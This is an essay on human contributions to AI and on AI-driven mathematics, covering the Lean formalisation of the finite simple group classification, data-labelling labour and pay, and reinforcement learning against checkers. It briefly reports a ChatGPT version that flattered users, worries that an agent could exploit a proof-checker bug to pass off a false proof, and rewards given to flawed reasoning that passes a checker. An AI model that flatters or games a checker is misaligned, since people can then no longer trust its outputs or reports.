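On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of one of the largest theorems in mathematics, the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. One rotation followed by another always gives a rotation in the collection, and every rotation can be undone by a rotation in the collection. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as atoms are the building blocks of molecules. The theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of exactly 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

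Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) tells the story of the new version of the proof with AI agents as the heroes. The Chinese article's headline says that AI has completed the biggest mathematical proof in human history and that a mathematician wept on the spot. In its account, dozens of agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and produced about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed many small slips in the published articles and 34 more serious problems. The worst was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which depended on a false claim. The project got around this by proving a new theorem.

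The same events can also be described as the work of people. A hundred mathematicians came up with the ideas over several decades. Axiom's mathematicians and engineers chose the theorem, gave the agents a plan based on 139 papers and books, and directed the work. They turned to the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the false step, and the repair built on a theory that Solomon had published in 1976. On the project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, gives a suggested citation that lists 31 people and no AI system.

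Crediting the agents explains the timing. Mathematicians closed the last major gap in the original proof in 2004, so the articles had been available to translate for more than twenty years. If the 31 people on the list had written the Lean version themselves in 24 days, each would have had to write about 58,000 lines a day. Mentioning only the people leaves out what changed. Crediting the agents also gives reason to expect that similar software could soon check other long proofs.

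It does not explain why the job was possible. Without those 500 articles, the agents would have had to discover the proof as well as translate it, which is a very different task. The story about people suggests that such projects will go best where mathematicians have already written a lot down, and that a gap in the record may send a company back to the experts. That story also identifies someone to ask when a definition turns out to be wrong.

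Neither Lanier's account nor that of Farrell and colleagues quite fits Axiom's system in one respect. A compressed summary of the literature should repeat the literature's mistakes, including one that had stood since 1986. Axiom's system could avoid this because Lean rejects a false step, however many published articles contain it. The language models may still have been summaries of human work, but combined with the checker they could correct that work.

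Some differences between the two stories, such as how much of the planning people did, are questions of fact that choosing a perspective can't settle. Huxiu credits Axiom's software with dividing the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Cureton and colleagues show 108 milestones in a blueprint that the team gave to the agents. These accounts could both be true if the team used the software to draw up the blueprint.

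### Whose name goes on the paper?

Mathematicians have to settle the question because a paper must name its authors. In June 2026 a group of them issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. One value they want to preserve is that each result has specific authors, who take credit for finding it and responsibility for its correctness. Much as Lanier had complained on behalf of translators, they complain that models trained on published mathematics often return results without properly citing the human work behind them.

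*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (*Quanta Magazine*, November 2026) reports that the declaration reserves credit for people, while OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author. Anthropic's practice in effect describes AI as an entity. OpenAI's names neither the model nor the staff. Individuals also credit AI differently. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, he presented it as something he had done "working with Claude".

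Most mathematicians who disclose AI use say it played a smaller role. Tara Abrishami of the research group Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). By late November, *Quanta* put the share disclosing AI contributions at about half.

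Lanier hopes that people will count for more if AI is seen as a tool rather than a creature, but calling AI a tool does not necessarily protect the people who use it. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) insists that AI is a tool, yet proposes to subtract from an author's credit everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. Authors would still get credit for work such as choosing the problem, making the decisive observation or creating a new concept, but their share would shrink as the tools improved.

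Others think it should matter less who makes a discovery. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that language models can produce a decent result within an hour with little or no help from a mathematician. They want the profession to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records and to value understanding and judgment instead. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries.

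Authorship has always combined having found the result and being answerable for it. A model may have found the decisive step in a proof, but it cannot lose its reputation if the step is wrong. Listing Claude as the author therefore gives readers some information about how the proof came about, but they still have to work out who is answerable for it.

### Defining AGI by performance

People who expect AGI can answer the complaint about names by defining AGI in terms of what it does. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues adopted a definition of AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. This definition does not mention consciousness, how engineers built the system, or whose data they used, so it would apply equally to an entity and to a collaboration.

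To carry out the test, an assessor could pick 1,000 tasks, from reading a map to drafting a contract, and record how well the median person does each one. A system that did as well as the median person on 800 of them would be an AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means nine in ten. The choice of tasks matters even more, since a machine would score higher on a list full of algebra than on one full of nursing.

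So Lanier and Weyl's objection still applies in a narrower form, because somebody has to decide which tasks count. Bender raises a similar question when she asks what should count as something people can do. But a threshold can be good even if people chose it. Legislators choose the legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood, and a driver is then either over it or under it. Once an assessor has published the list of tasks and the pass mark, the result will not depend on whether anyone regards the machine as a colleague or as a mash-up of the internet.

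A definition of this kind answers the essay's first claim, at least for AGI. It does not address the claim about hidden human work, because a system could pass the test even if everything it learned came from people who were never paid.

### Where a belief comes from

People use the word "ideology" in several ways. In the neutral sense of a shared outlook, Lanier's humanism is as much an ideology as belief in AI. Critics often use the word in a stronger sense, for a belief that people hold because it serves an interest, usually their own or their employer's. Sometimes they also mean that the belief is false and hides how things really are, and the title of the WIRED essay suggests this sense.

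Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for concluding that a belief is false merely because of how it originated. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor reason to believe anything about benzene, but chemists later confirmed the ring structure by better means.

Lanier often explains belief in AI by its origins. He told UnHerd that his colleagues grew up on *Terminator* and *Star Trek* and want to live out the stories. Boran reports that on StarTalk he suggested that highly paid young men who think they are the centre of the universe will naturally think they are making God, and admitted he had been much the same at 20. Bender traces the term to a grant application. Even if all of this is true, a machine could still match the median person on most cognitive tasks. It would be just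 as unfair to dismiss Lanier's view because he has spent years promoting a scheme to pay people for data.

Where a belief comes from affects how far one should take somebody's word for it. If the founder of an AI company would predict AGI whether or not the evidence favoured it, the founder's confidence adds nothing to the evidence, and it makes sense to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the founder's hopes. The Lean version of the classification is evidence of that kind, because a computer can recheck each step, and the result doesn't depend on who paid for the work or what they wanted to be true.

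## How much human work is inside an AI system?

A current language model depends on an enormous amount of human work. Most of it is writing that people did for other reasons, and specialists now supply a smaller but increasingly expensive part. Lanier and Weyl were right about this in 2020. Their claim that the idea of AI hides the work is weaker, because subcontracting, secrecy and product design account for much of the hiding.

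### The people who wrote the text

Developers begin by pretraining a model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a very large collection of text. The model takes in a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the writer actually used slightly more probable. After trillions of these predictions, the model has absorbed a good deal of grammar, fact and style, because all of them help it predict.

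Pretraining doesn't need people to add labels, as in the essay's example of cats and dogs, because the next word each writer chose serves as the label. Developers could therefore use billions of existing pages without asking anyone for new work, and most of the people who wrote those pages had no way of noticing that their writing was being used.

Lanier and Weyl mentioned in WIRED that OpenAI had trained its text generator on millions of websites. That model, GPT-2, learned from about 40 gigabytes of text. By 2025 Meta reported training its Llama 4 models on more than 30 trillion tokens, and Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen3. At three quarters of a word per token, a rule of thumb for English, Alibaba's collection would be about 27 trillion words. Reading it day and night at 250 words a minute would take about 200,000 years. Earlier models generated some of that text, but people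 wrote the material those models had learned from. Hardly any of the writers were paid for this use, though some publishers have since sold licences and others have sued.

### The people who show a model how to answer

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. If a user asks it a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Companies correct this by training the model on human feedback.

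OpenAI described the standard method in a 2022 paper on its InstructGPT model. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some of roughly 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to each of many other prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a second network, a reward model, which scores answers. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The language model then wrote more answers, and the training program adjusted it toward answers that scored well.

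People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but had only been pretrained. So a few dozen people can greatly change how a model behaves. They could do this with so little work because the model had already learned from millions of writers, so hours of work are a poor measure of what any one group contributes.

Companies still hire people to do this work. In November 2026 a recruiter emailed the science journalist John Horgan on behalf of Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI models for other companies. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) reprints the email, which invited him to join a network of "generalists" who write prompts and reference answers and grade what models produce.

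### The specialists

A generalist can tell whether an answer is clear, but may not know whether a contract is sound or a diagnosis is safe. In programming, a computer can often check an answer by running the code. Few other jobs have such a test, so AI companies pay professionals to write tests for them.

This work usually takes the form of a rubric, a detailed checklist for a good answer. For a question about ending a lease, a lawyer might require the answer to give the correct notice period, name the relevant law, and avoid inventing court cases. Another model can use the rubric to mark thousands of attempts. Each decision people made when labelling photographs supplied one example, whereas a company can reuse a rubric for as much training as its computing power allows. This helps explain why companies will pay more for an hour of rubric writing.

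Josh Dzieza interviewed dozens of workers for a feature in The Verge about this work. Some wrote "stumpers", requests meant to make a model fail. Others did what Mercor calls world-building. A team of lawyers, consultants or bankers played the staff of an imaginary company, with email accounts and calendars, and wrote a hundred or more documents about a project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. Another team then looked for tasks in this imaginary office that a model could not do.

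Other companies use material from real offices. Shao (2026) reports in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* that Ooak, a company in Paris, licenses corporate data and builds simulated workplaces for AI training. The licence fee goes to the company that owns the documents, which need not share it with the employees who wrote them. Mercor bought a similar business, Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of workplace applications for agents to practise in.

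In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, argues that far more of this work remains. He writes that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested a model. He also thinks an agent needs to know how a particular company does a job as well as how it is done in general. That sounds right for many jobs, but Foody sells the service that would fill the gap. Whether models could learn such things by practising without human examples is a separate question.

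### Users and moderators

Users are the largest group of contributors to a finished product. Researchers at OpenAI and Harvard reported in 2025 that about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT some 18 billion messages a week. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would ask users to choose whether it could train on their chats. Both companies exclude business customers by default.

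Users can change a model without meaning to. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later explained that it had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Each user was rating a single reply, but the combined ratings helped make the model more flattering to everyone.

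The most unpleasant work is identifying harmful material. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that OpenAI had used workers in Kenya to label passages about violence and sexual abuse, so that it could train a filter to recognise such text. OpenAI paid Sama, the contractor that employed them, $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally.

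### From two dollars an hour to four hundred

By October 2026 recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Other specialists can also earn $150 an hour or more, though bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even the best-paid workers as expendable.

Lanier and Weyl partly foresaw this change. They cited research on "machine teaching" suggesting that people who take an active part and choose their examples carefully can train a system at much lower cost. AI companies have evidently come to value careful examples. But Lanier and Weyl expected such workers to understand the systems they were improving, as Toyota's workers understood the production line. Dzieza found people who did not know which company's model they were training.

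The industry still uses cheap labellers as well as expensive experts. Dzieza reported that about 5,000 people were tagging the contents of Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor, at $21 an hour. In November 2025 Mercor ended the project and invited thousands of them to do the same work on a renamed project for $16 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Many other workers told him that pay fell and deadlines tightened as a project went on. Projects also stopped without warning, so an attractive hourly rate might last only a few days, and people waited unpaid at their computers in case more tasks arrived.

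The companies' revenue gives a better idea of the scale. Reuters put Surge AI's 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion and Scale AI's at $870 million. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a financial document obtained by The Information. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, adds that about 91% of this came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models that other products use. Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for the six months.

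Foody writes that more than five million experts in Mercor's network earn money by training models. Split equally among five million people, $410 million is about $82 each for half a year, so most of them must have earned little or nothing. Dzieza reports Mercor's estimate that about 30,000 people work on its platform in a given week. Split among 30,000 people, the same money would be a little over $500 a week each, which a lawyer on $400 an hour would earn in about 80 minutes.

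The contractors' share may also shrink. Mercor told investors it expects its gross margin, the part of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If contractors remain the main cost, they would then receive less than half of what customers pay.

### China's labellers

Lanier and Weyl cited recent reporting for their claim that data labellers were China's greatest advantage in AI. In November 2018 Li Yuan reported in *The New York Times* that labelling companies in smaller Chinese cities paid young people a modest wage to mark up photographs and videos. The Chinese government encouraged this work. In February 2020, a month before the essay appeared, the labour ministry added "AI trainer" to its official list of occupations.

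This shows that the workforce existed, but not that it gave China an advantage, let alone its greatest one. American companies were buying the same kind of work from contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines. To show that China was ahead, Lanier and Weyl would have needed to compare how much useful data each country's companies could get for their money.

In expert work, the companies that serve American laboratories now seem to be much larger than their Chinese counterparts. The Information's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* puts one prominent Chinese supplier's orders at $30 million, about 5% of what Mercor took in over six months. Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. One supplier's orders don't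 measure a whole country's workforce, since developers may hire people directly. Still, if China's labelling workforce gave it a decisive lead in 2020, that lead is hard to see in the market for expert work.

### What search engines owe to Wikipedia

Nobody outside a laboratory can easily remove one group's writing from a language model and see how much worse the model gets. Researchers have run a similar test on a search engine, and Lanier and Weyl cited such research when they wrote that the value of search engines would plummet without Wikipedia.

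*The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, a 2017 paper by McMahon, Johnson and Hecht, reports an experiment with 22 people. The researchers installed a browser extension on their computers for two to three weeks and told them only that it recorded their searches. In randomly chosen search sessions, the extension also removed all Wikipedia content from Google's results. People clicked on a result 26.1% of the time when the results included Wikipedia links, but only 14.0% of the time when the extension hid them.

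The effect was large, but the study was small. Most of the participants were students of science, engineering or medicine, and their average age was 23. Once the researchers allowed for differences between individuals, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.065, when the usual threshold is 0.05). Google would also have had years to find substitutes if Wikipedia had never existed. But the extension could not remove what Google's ranking software had already learned from Wikipedia, so the experiment may understate how much Google relies on it.

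In *Measuring the Importance of User-Generated Content to Search Engines*, Vincent, Johnson and colleagues (2019) examined six kinds of Google search and found Wikipedia on more than 80% of first pages of results for trending and controversial topics. No other website appeared nearly as often. Other material from ordinary users hardly mattered. The tweets in the results, for example, came almost entirely from companies and politicians.

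Vincent and Hecht (2020), in *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links*, repeated the exercise with 432 searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Wikipedia appeared on 81–84% of results pages for common searches, 67–72% for trending ones and 16–54% for medical ones. The figure for common searches is less impressive than it looks, because the most common search was "facebook", and someone who types that probably wants to visit Facebook, not read an encyclopedia article about it.

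These studies support the claim that search engines would be much less useful without Wikipedia, but they do not show that the companies would lose a similar share of their income. Vincent and colleagues found Wikipedia less often in searches about insurance and loans, which are some of the searches that earn Google the most. Advertisers were bidding up to $514 for a single click on them. The studies also do not support the essay's broader claim that value comes from everyone online, because most of the dependence they measured was on one community of volunteers.

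### Who hides the work?

This work is not much of a secret. When Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026, Foody wrote in his announcement that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it". He has an obvious interest in saying so. But if belief in AI depended on overlooking people, it would be strange for one of the industry's most successful young companies to advertise their work.

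The details are much harder to find. The workers in Dzieza's reporting knew their projects by code names and their customer as "the client", and they had signed agreements not to describe what they did. A lawyer who writes a rubric for training a chatbot cannot find out which chatbot it was used for, and someone who gets good legal advice from that chatbot cannot find out whether a lawyer wrote the rubric. Paying workers does not ensure that they are recognised either, since Lanier and Weyl themselves complained that China's labellers, who earned wages, went unrecognised.

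Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for keeping this work secret. Rivals could work out where a laboratory's model is weak from a list of the problems it is buying. Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that secrecy also holds down pay, because workers can't ask for what their work is worth if they can't prove what they have done. Companies can have these motives without believing that machines are becoming independent of people. Clothing brands have also used layers of subcontractors that customers never hear about, even though everyone knows that people make the clothes.

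The design of a product can also hide the people whose work it uses. In a second experiment, McMahon and his colleagues paid 224 people to look things up on Google, which often answers questions in a panel beside the results, using text that comes largely from Wikipedia. When the panels were visible, 52% of participants said they had found their answer on Google and 22% credited Wikipedia. When a browser extension removed the panels, only 9% credited Google and 34% credited Wikipedia. People tended to credit the page they were looking at, even though Google had not called anything AI.

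Lanier and Weyl's explanation may still account for part of the problem. Someone who believes that a model taught itself law will not ask whose work it learned from, so the company has less need to hide the contributors. The belief may also affect the companies' own staff, if they come to see contributors as a temporary expense until a machine can do without them. A researcher could test the effect on the public by describing the same answer either as the work of an AI or as a summary of what lawyers have written, then asking people who deserves to be paid for it. Without such evidence, contracts and product design are the better-supported explanation.

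### Does past work make AI different?

One could accept all of this and still object that every technology contains past human work, so human contributions alone can't show that AI is not a technology. A pocket calculator depends on centuries of mathematics, and a car on generations of metalworkers, yet nobody concludes that a car is a collaboration and not a machine.

This is a good reply to the essay's title but a weaker one to its complaint about who gets the money, because the people who contribute to an AI system often have to compete with it. Clerks who did sums for a living lost work to the calculator, but engineers didn't need the clerks' ledgers to build it. AI companies do need copywriters' work to build a system that writes copy. One person Dzieza interviewed had turned to content marketing for a stable career, found that AI had automated much of the work, and ended up writing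 sample answers for a chatbot.

Wikipedia has a similar problem. McMahon and colleagues found that when they removed Google's panels, the share of searches that led to a Wikipedia visit rose from 11.1% to 20.5%. Wikipedia finds its new editors and many of its donors among its visitors, so a search engine that answers questions with Wikipedia's text may weaken Wikipedia. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that visits by people had fallen by about 8% in a year. It partly blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly.

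AI still differs from older technologies only in degree. In an interview with Dzieza, the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote *How AI Fails Us* with Weyl and others, compared data workers to the weavers of the industrial revolution. Weavers had been independent craftsmen until new machines drove them into factories, where they worked longer hours for less money. But weavers' skills stayed useful for as long as people wanted handwoven cloth, while some data workers reduce the demand for their own skills by doing their jobs. Dzieza spoke to a man with a master's degree in linguistics who had written rubrics steadily for a year. Late in 2025 he began to run out of questions that the model could not answer, even about obscure theories and little-known languages. He had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but soon he struggled to write one. The project ended, and five months later he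 had not found another.

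## Can AI improve without people supplying the examples?

AI systems can improve a great deal without being shown how to solve a problem, provided that something can check their solutions. Lanier and Weyl described this condition fairly in 2020 but badly underestimated how much it would allow. They wrote in WIRED that training without human data works only for a narrow class of problems, which are "rare and not representative of real-world problems". Six years later the class includes much of mathematics and programming, though it still leaves out many of the judgments that people make at work, such as which problem to work on.

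### How a system learns from a checker

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. It works best on verifiable tasks, whose answers a computer can check mechanically. Suppose an engineer wants a language model to get better at number puzzles, and one puzzle asks how many three-digit numbers are divisible by 7. The answer is 128. One common method works like this:

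1. The model writes 16 attempts. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A short program, the checker, compares the last line of each attempt with 128. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
3. The training program calculates how each attempt did compared with the group. It subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A right attempt then scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one about −0.6.
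4. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens in the right attempts become slightly more probable and those in the wrong attempts slightly less.

The engineer repeats this with thousands of other puzzles. If the model succeeds more often when it double-checks its arithmetic, it starts to double-check more often, without anyone having to show it a method.

The procedure has two weaknesses. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. The model must therefore start out good enough to succeed occasionally. The training also reinforces any attempt that passes the checker, so one that reaches 128 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

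### Go without human games

The best-known early success was in Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, had started by imitating the moves people played in about 30 million positions. In October 2017 DeepMind described a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself.

AlphaGo Zero's moves were random at first. Before each move, the program explored 1,600 possible continuations, which usually led it to a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone. Engineers then trained the network to predict the search's results and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search better. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

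Lanier and Weyl's answer to this was that the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. They could have added that a self-taught program learns only from the positions its own play produces. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a self-taught program far stronger than any professional. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while distracting it with moves elsewhere on the board, a plan that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. People hardly ever play this way, and evidently KataGo had not done so against itself often enough to learn the defence.

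### Reasoning models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that much the same kind of training worked for language models. Its model R1-Zero practised on problems in mathematics, programming and science, without any worked solutions to imitate. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, the share of questions it answered correctly on a single try rose from 15.6% before this training to 71.0% afterwards. Its solutions also became longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had rewarded only correct answers and a set format.

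R1-Zero still depended on people. DeepSeek built it from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, presumably mostly human writing. Without that pretraining, it would have failed nearly every problem, leaving almost nothing to reinforce. People also wrote most of the problems, worked out the answers and programmed the checkers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to using examples for the released model, R1, with several thousand samples of readable reasoning.

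Researchers have tried to do without some of these contributions. In *Absolute Zero*, a May 2025 paper, Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a model make up its own programming puzzles and solve them. Running the code produced the correct answers, so people didn't have to supply them. They reported that the model did better in mathematics and programming than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had chosen. But they still started with a model pretrained on human text.

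In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues raised a more serious doubt about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. They let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning helped when a model had one attempt, but with as many as 256, the original pretrained model often solved more problems than the trained one. This suggests that the training mostly made models more reliable at finding solutions they could already produce occasionally. If so, their pretraining, and therefore human writing, might limit what they could ever do.

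That was a reasonable inference from the models of early 2025. It looks much less persuasive now that models have proved theorems nobody had proved before. A pretrained model might still produce the same proofs by chance given enough attempts, but if that would take trillions of trillions of attempts, such a limit has no practical importance.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which calculations have shortcuts. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through a three-by-three grid of the numbers 1 to 9, whose determinant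 is 0 and whose permanent is 450.

The determinant is far easier to compute than the permanent for large grids, though the two look almost equally easy. Each has about 2.4 quintillion terms for a 20-by-20 grid when written out in full. Students learn a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only addition and multiplication. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that have such shortcuts, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent.

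Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* grid needs at least about exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant *c*. A shortcut in Valiant's sense would need at most about *n*^*k* operations, or exp(*k* log *n*), for some fixed *k*. For large enough grids, (log *n*)^(4/3) exceeds *k* log *n* whatever *k* is, so no such shortcut exists. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2^*n* operations that the best known method needs.

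According to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. OpenAI released its proof about four hours later. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said the advance went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had.

Three days earlier, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he produced with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might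 come in 2050.

Alpöge released only the Lean code for the proof, about 17 million lines, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026). Volunteers took a day to confirm it. They compared the theorem in the code with a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, then ran the proof through several independent checkers (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

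None of this shows how much of Claude's skill came from human writing and how much from practice against checkers. The proof surely owes a lot to published mathematics, but people could not have supplied it as an example, because nobody had one. The essay describes training as people labeling cats and the machine learning their labels, which does not cover this case.

### Who builds the checkers?

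People do much of this work, and it has become harder. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to approve or reject every proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding bugs in such programs during 2026. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, which would be easier than finding a real one. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked. Even so, he created a new checker that comes with a proof of its own correctness, and volunteers used it on the Riemann proof just after he finished it.

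Writing a checker is human work, and Lanier and Weyl could fairly ask people to notice it. But it is very different economically from labelling photographs, because one checker, like a rubric, can judge millions of attempts. It also works just as well on theorems that its author could never prove. If AI systems came to depend mainly on checkers, they might need only a few thousand human contributors. That would be enough to refute the idea that machines are independent of people, but it would not give everyone else an income.

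People can also do some of the checking. Aaronson describes a new method for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the least total weight. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. Its three authors credited OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and spent their own time verifying and simplifying them. This division of work is nearly the reverse of what Lanier and Weyl expected.

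### Physics problems with an answer

Physicists have tested how far this ability extends beyond proofs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. One problem is to find the size of the first disturbances that develop when a fluid flows over a flat plate, which an agent can do by simulating the flow and measuring the result.

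Without hints, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

The agents also relied heavily on what people had written. Many of the problems require formulas from published papers, yet the same agent got 92% right without internet access. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Contributors often made a problem by changing the conditions in one of their own recent papers. In one case, an author took about a day to redo a published calculation in four spacetime dimensions instead of five.

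None of the problems was an important open question, because the organisers had advised contributors to publish any such result themselves. They also point out that a calculation comes late in research, after a physicist has built a theory, asked a good question about it, and turned the question into something they can calculate. By October 2026 AI agents had solved famous problems in mathematics but had not made a notable breakthrough on their own in theoretical physics. The difference makes sense if the agents are much better at answering questions than at choosing them, since mathematicians have been publishing lists of good unanswered questions for over a century.

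### Tasks without a checker

Anthropic researchers tested the choice of questions more directly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. Experienced researchers had already scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs in which these researchers strongly preferred one proposal. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human expert would agree on 77%.

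With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The gap between the model and the experts is less likely to be luck. But the answers counted as correct are the researchers' opinions, so a model with better judgment would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, and nobody will know for years which proposals would have succeeded.

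*IdeaTaste* (2026) replaces the experts' opinions with what a whole research community went on to do. It gave AI agents the literature of four fields of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers that researchers in each field published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching the papers. The agents were better at finding a field's general directions than the specific approaches that researchers used. This standard is also imperfect, because a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would count as a miss.

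Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own evaluation, agents built on leading models carried out AI research and wrote papers on it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers still expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they plan to repeat the test as new models come out.

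AI agents do much better at research when somebody has already decided what to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten known faults in language models, such as deception and flattery, with public tests for each. The agents devised training methods that significantly reduced all ten. Models did much worse on TASTE, and the lack of a test probably explains this better than the subject does, since TASTE also concerns AI safety.

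Fast checkers matter because training requires so many checks. Training on 10,000 problems with 16 attempts at each requires 160,000 checks. If each check takes one second, a single computer can finish in under two days. If each check is a six-month research project, the checks would take 80,000 years one after another. A company could run many projects at once, but it would have to pay for all of them. Lanier and Weyl excluded problems that depend on "ongoing measures of reality" from the class suited to self-training. It would be more accurate to say that such problems are slow and expensive to learn from.

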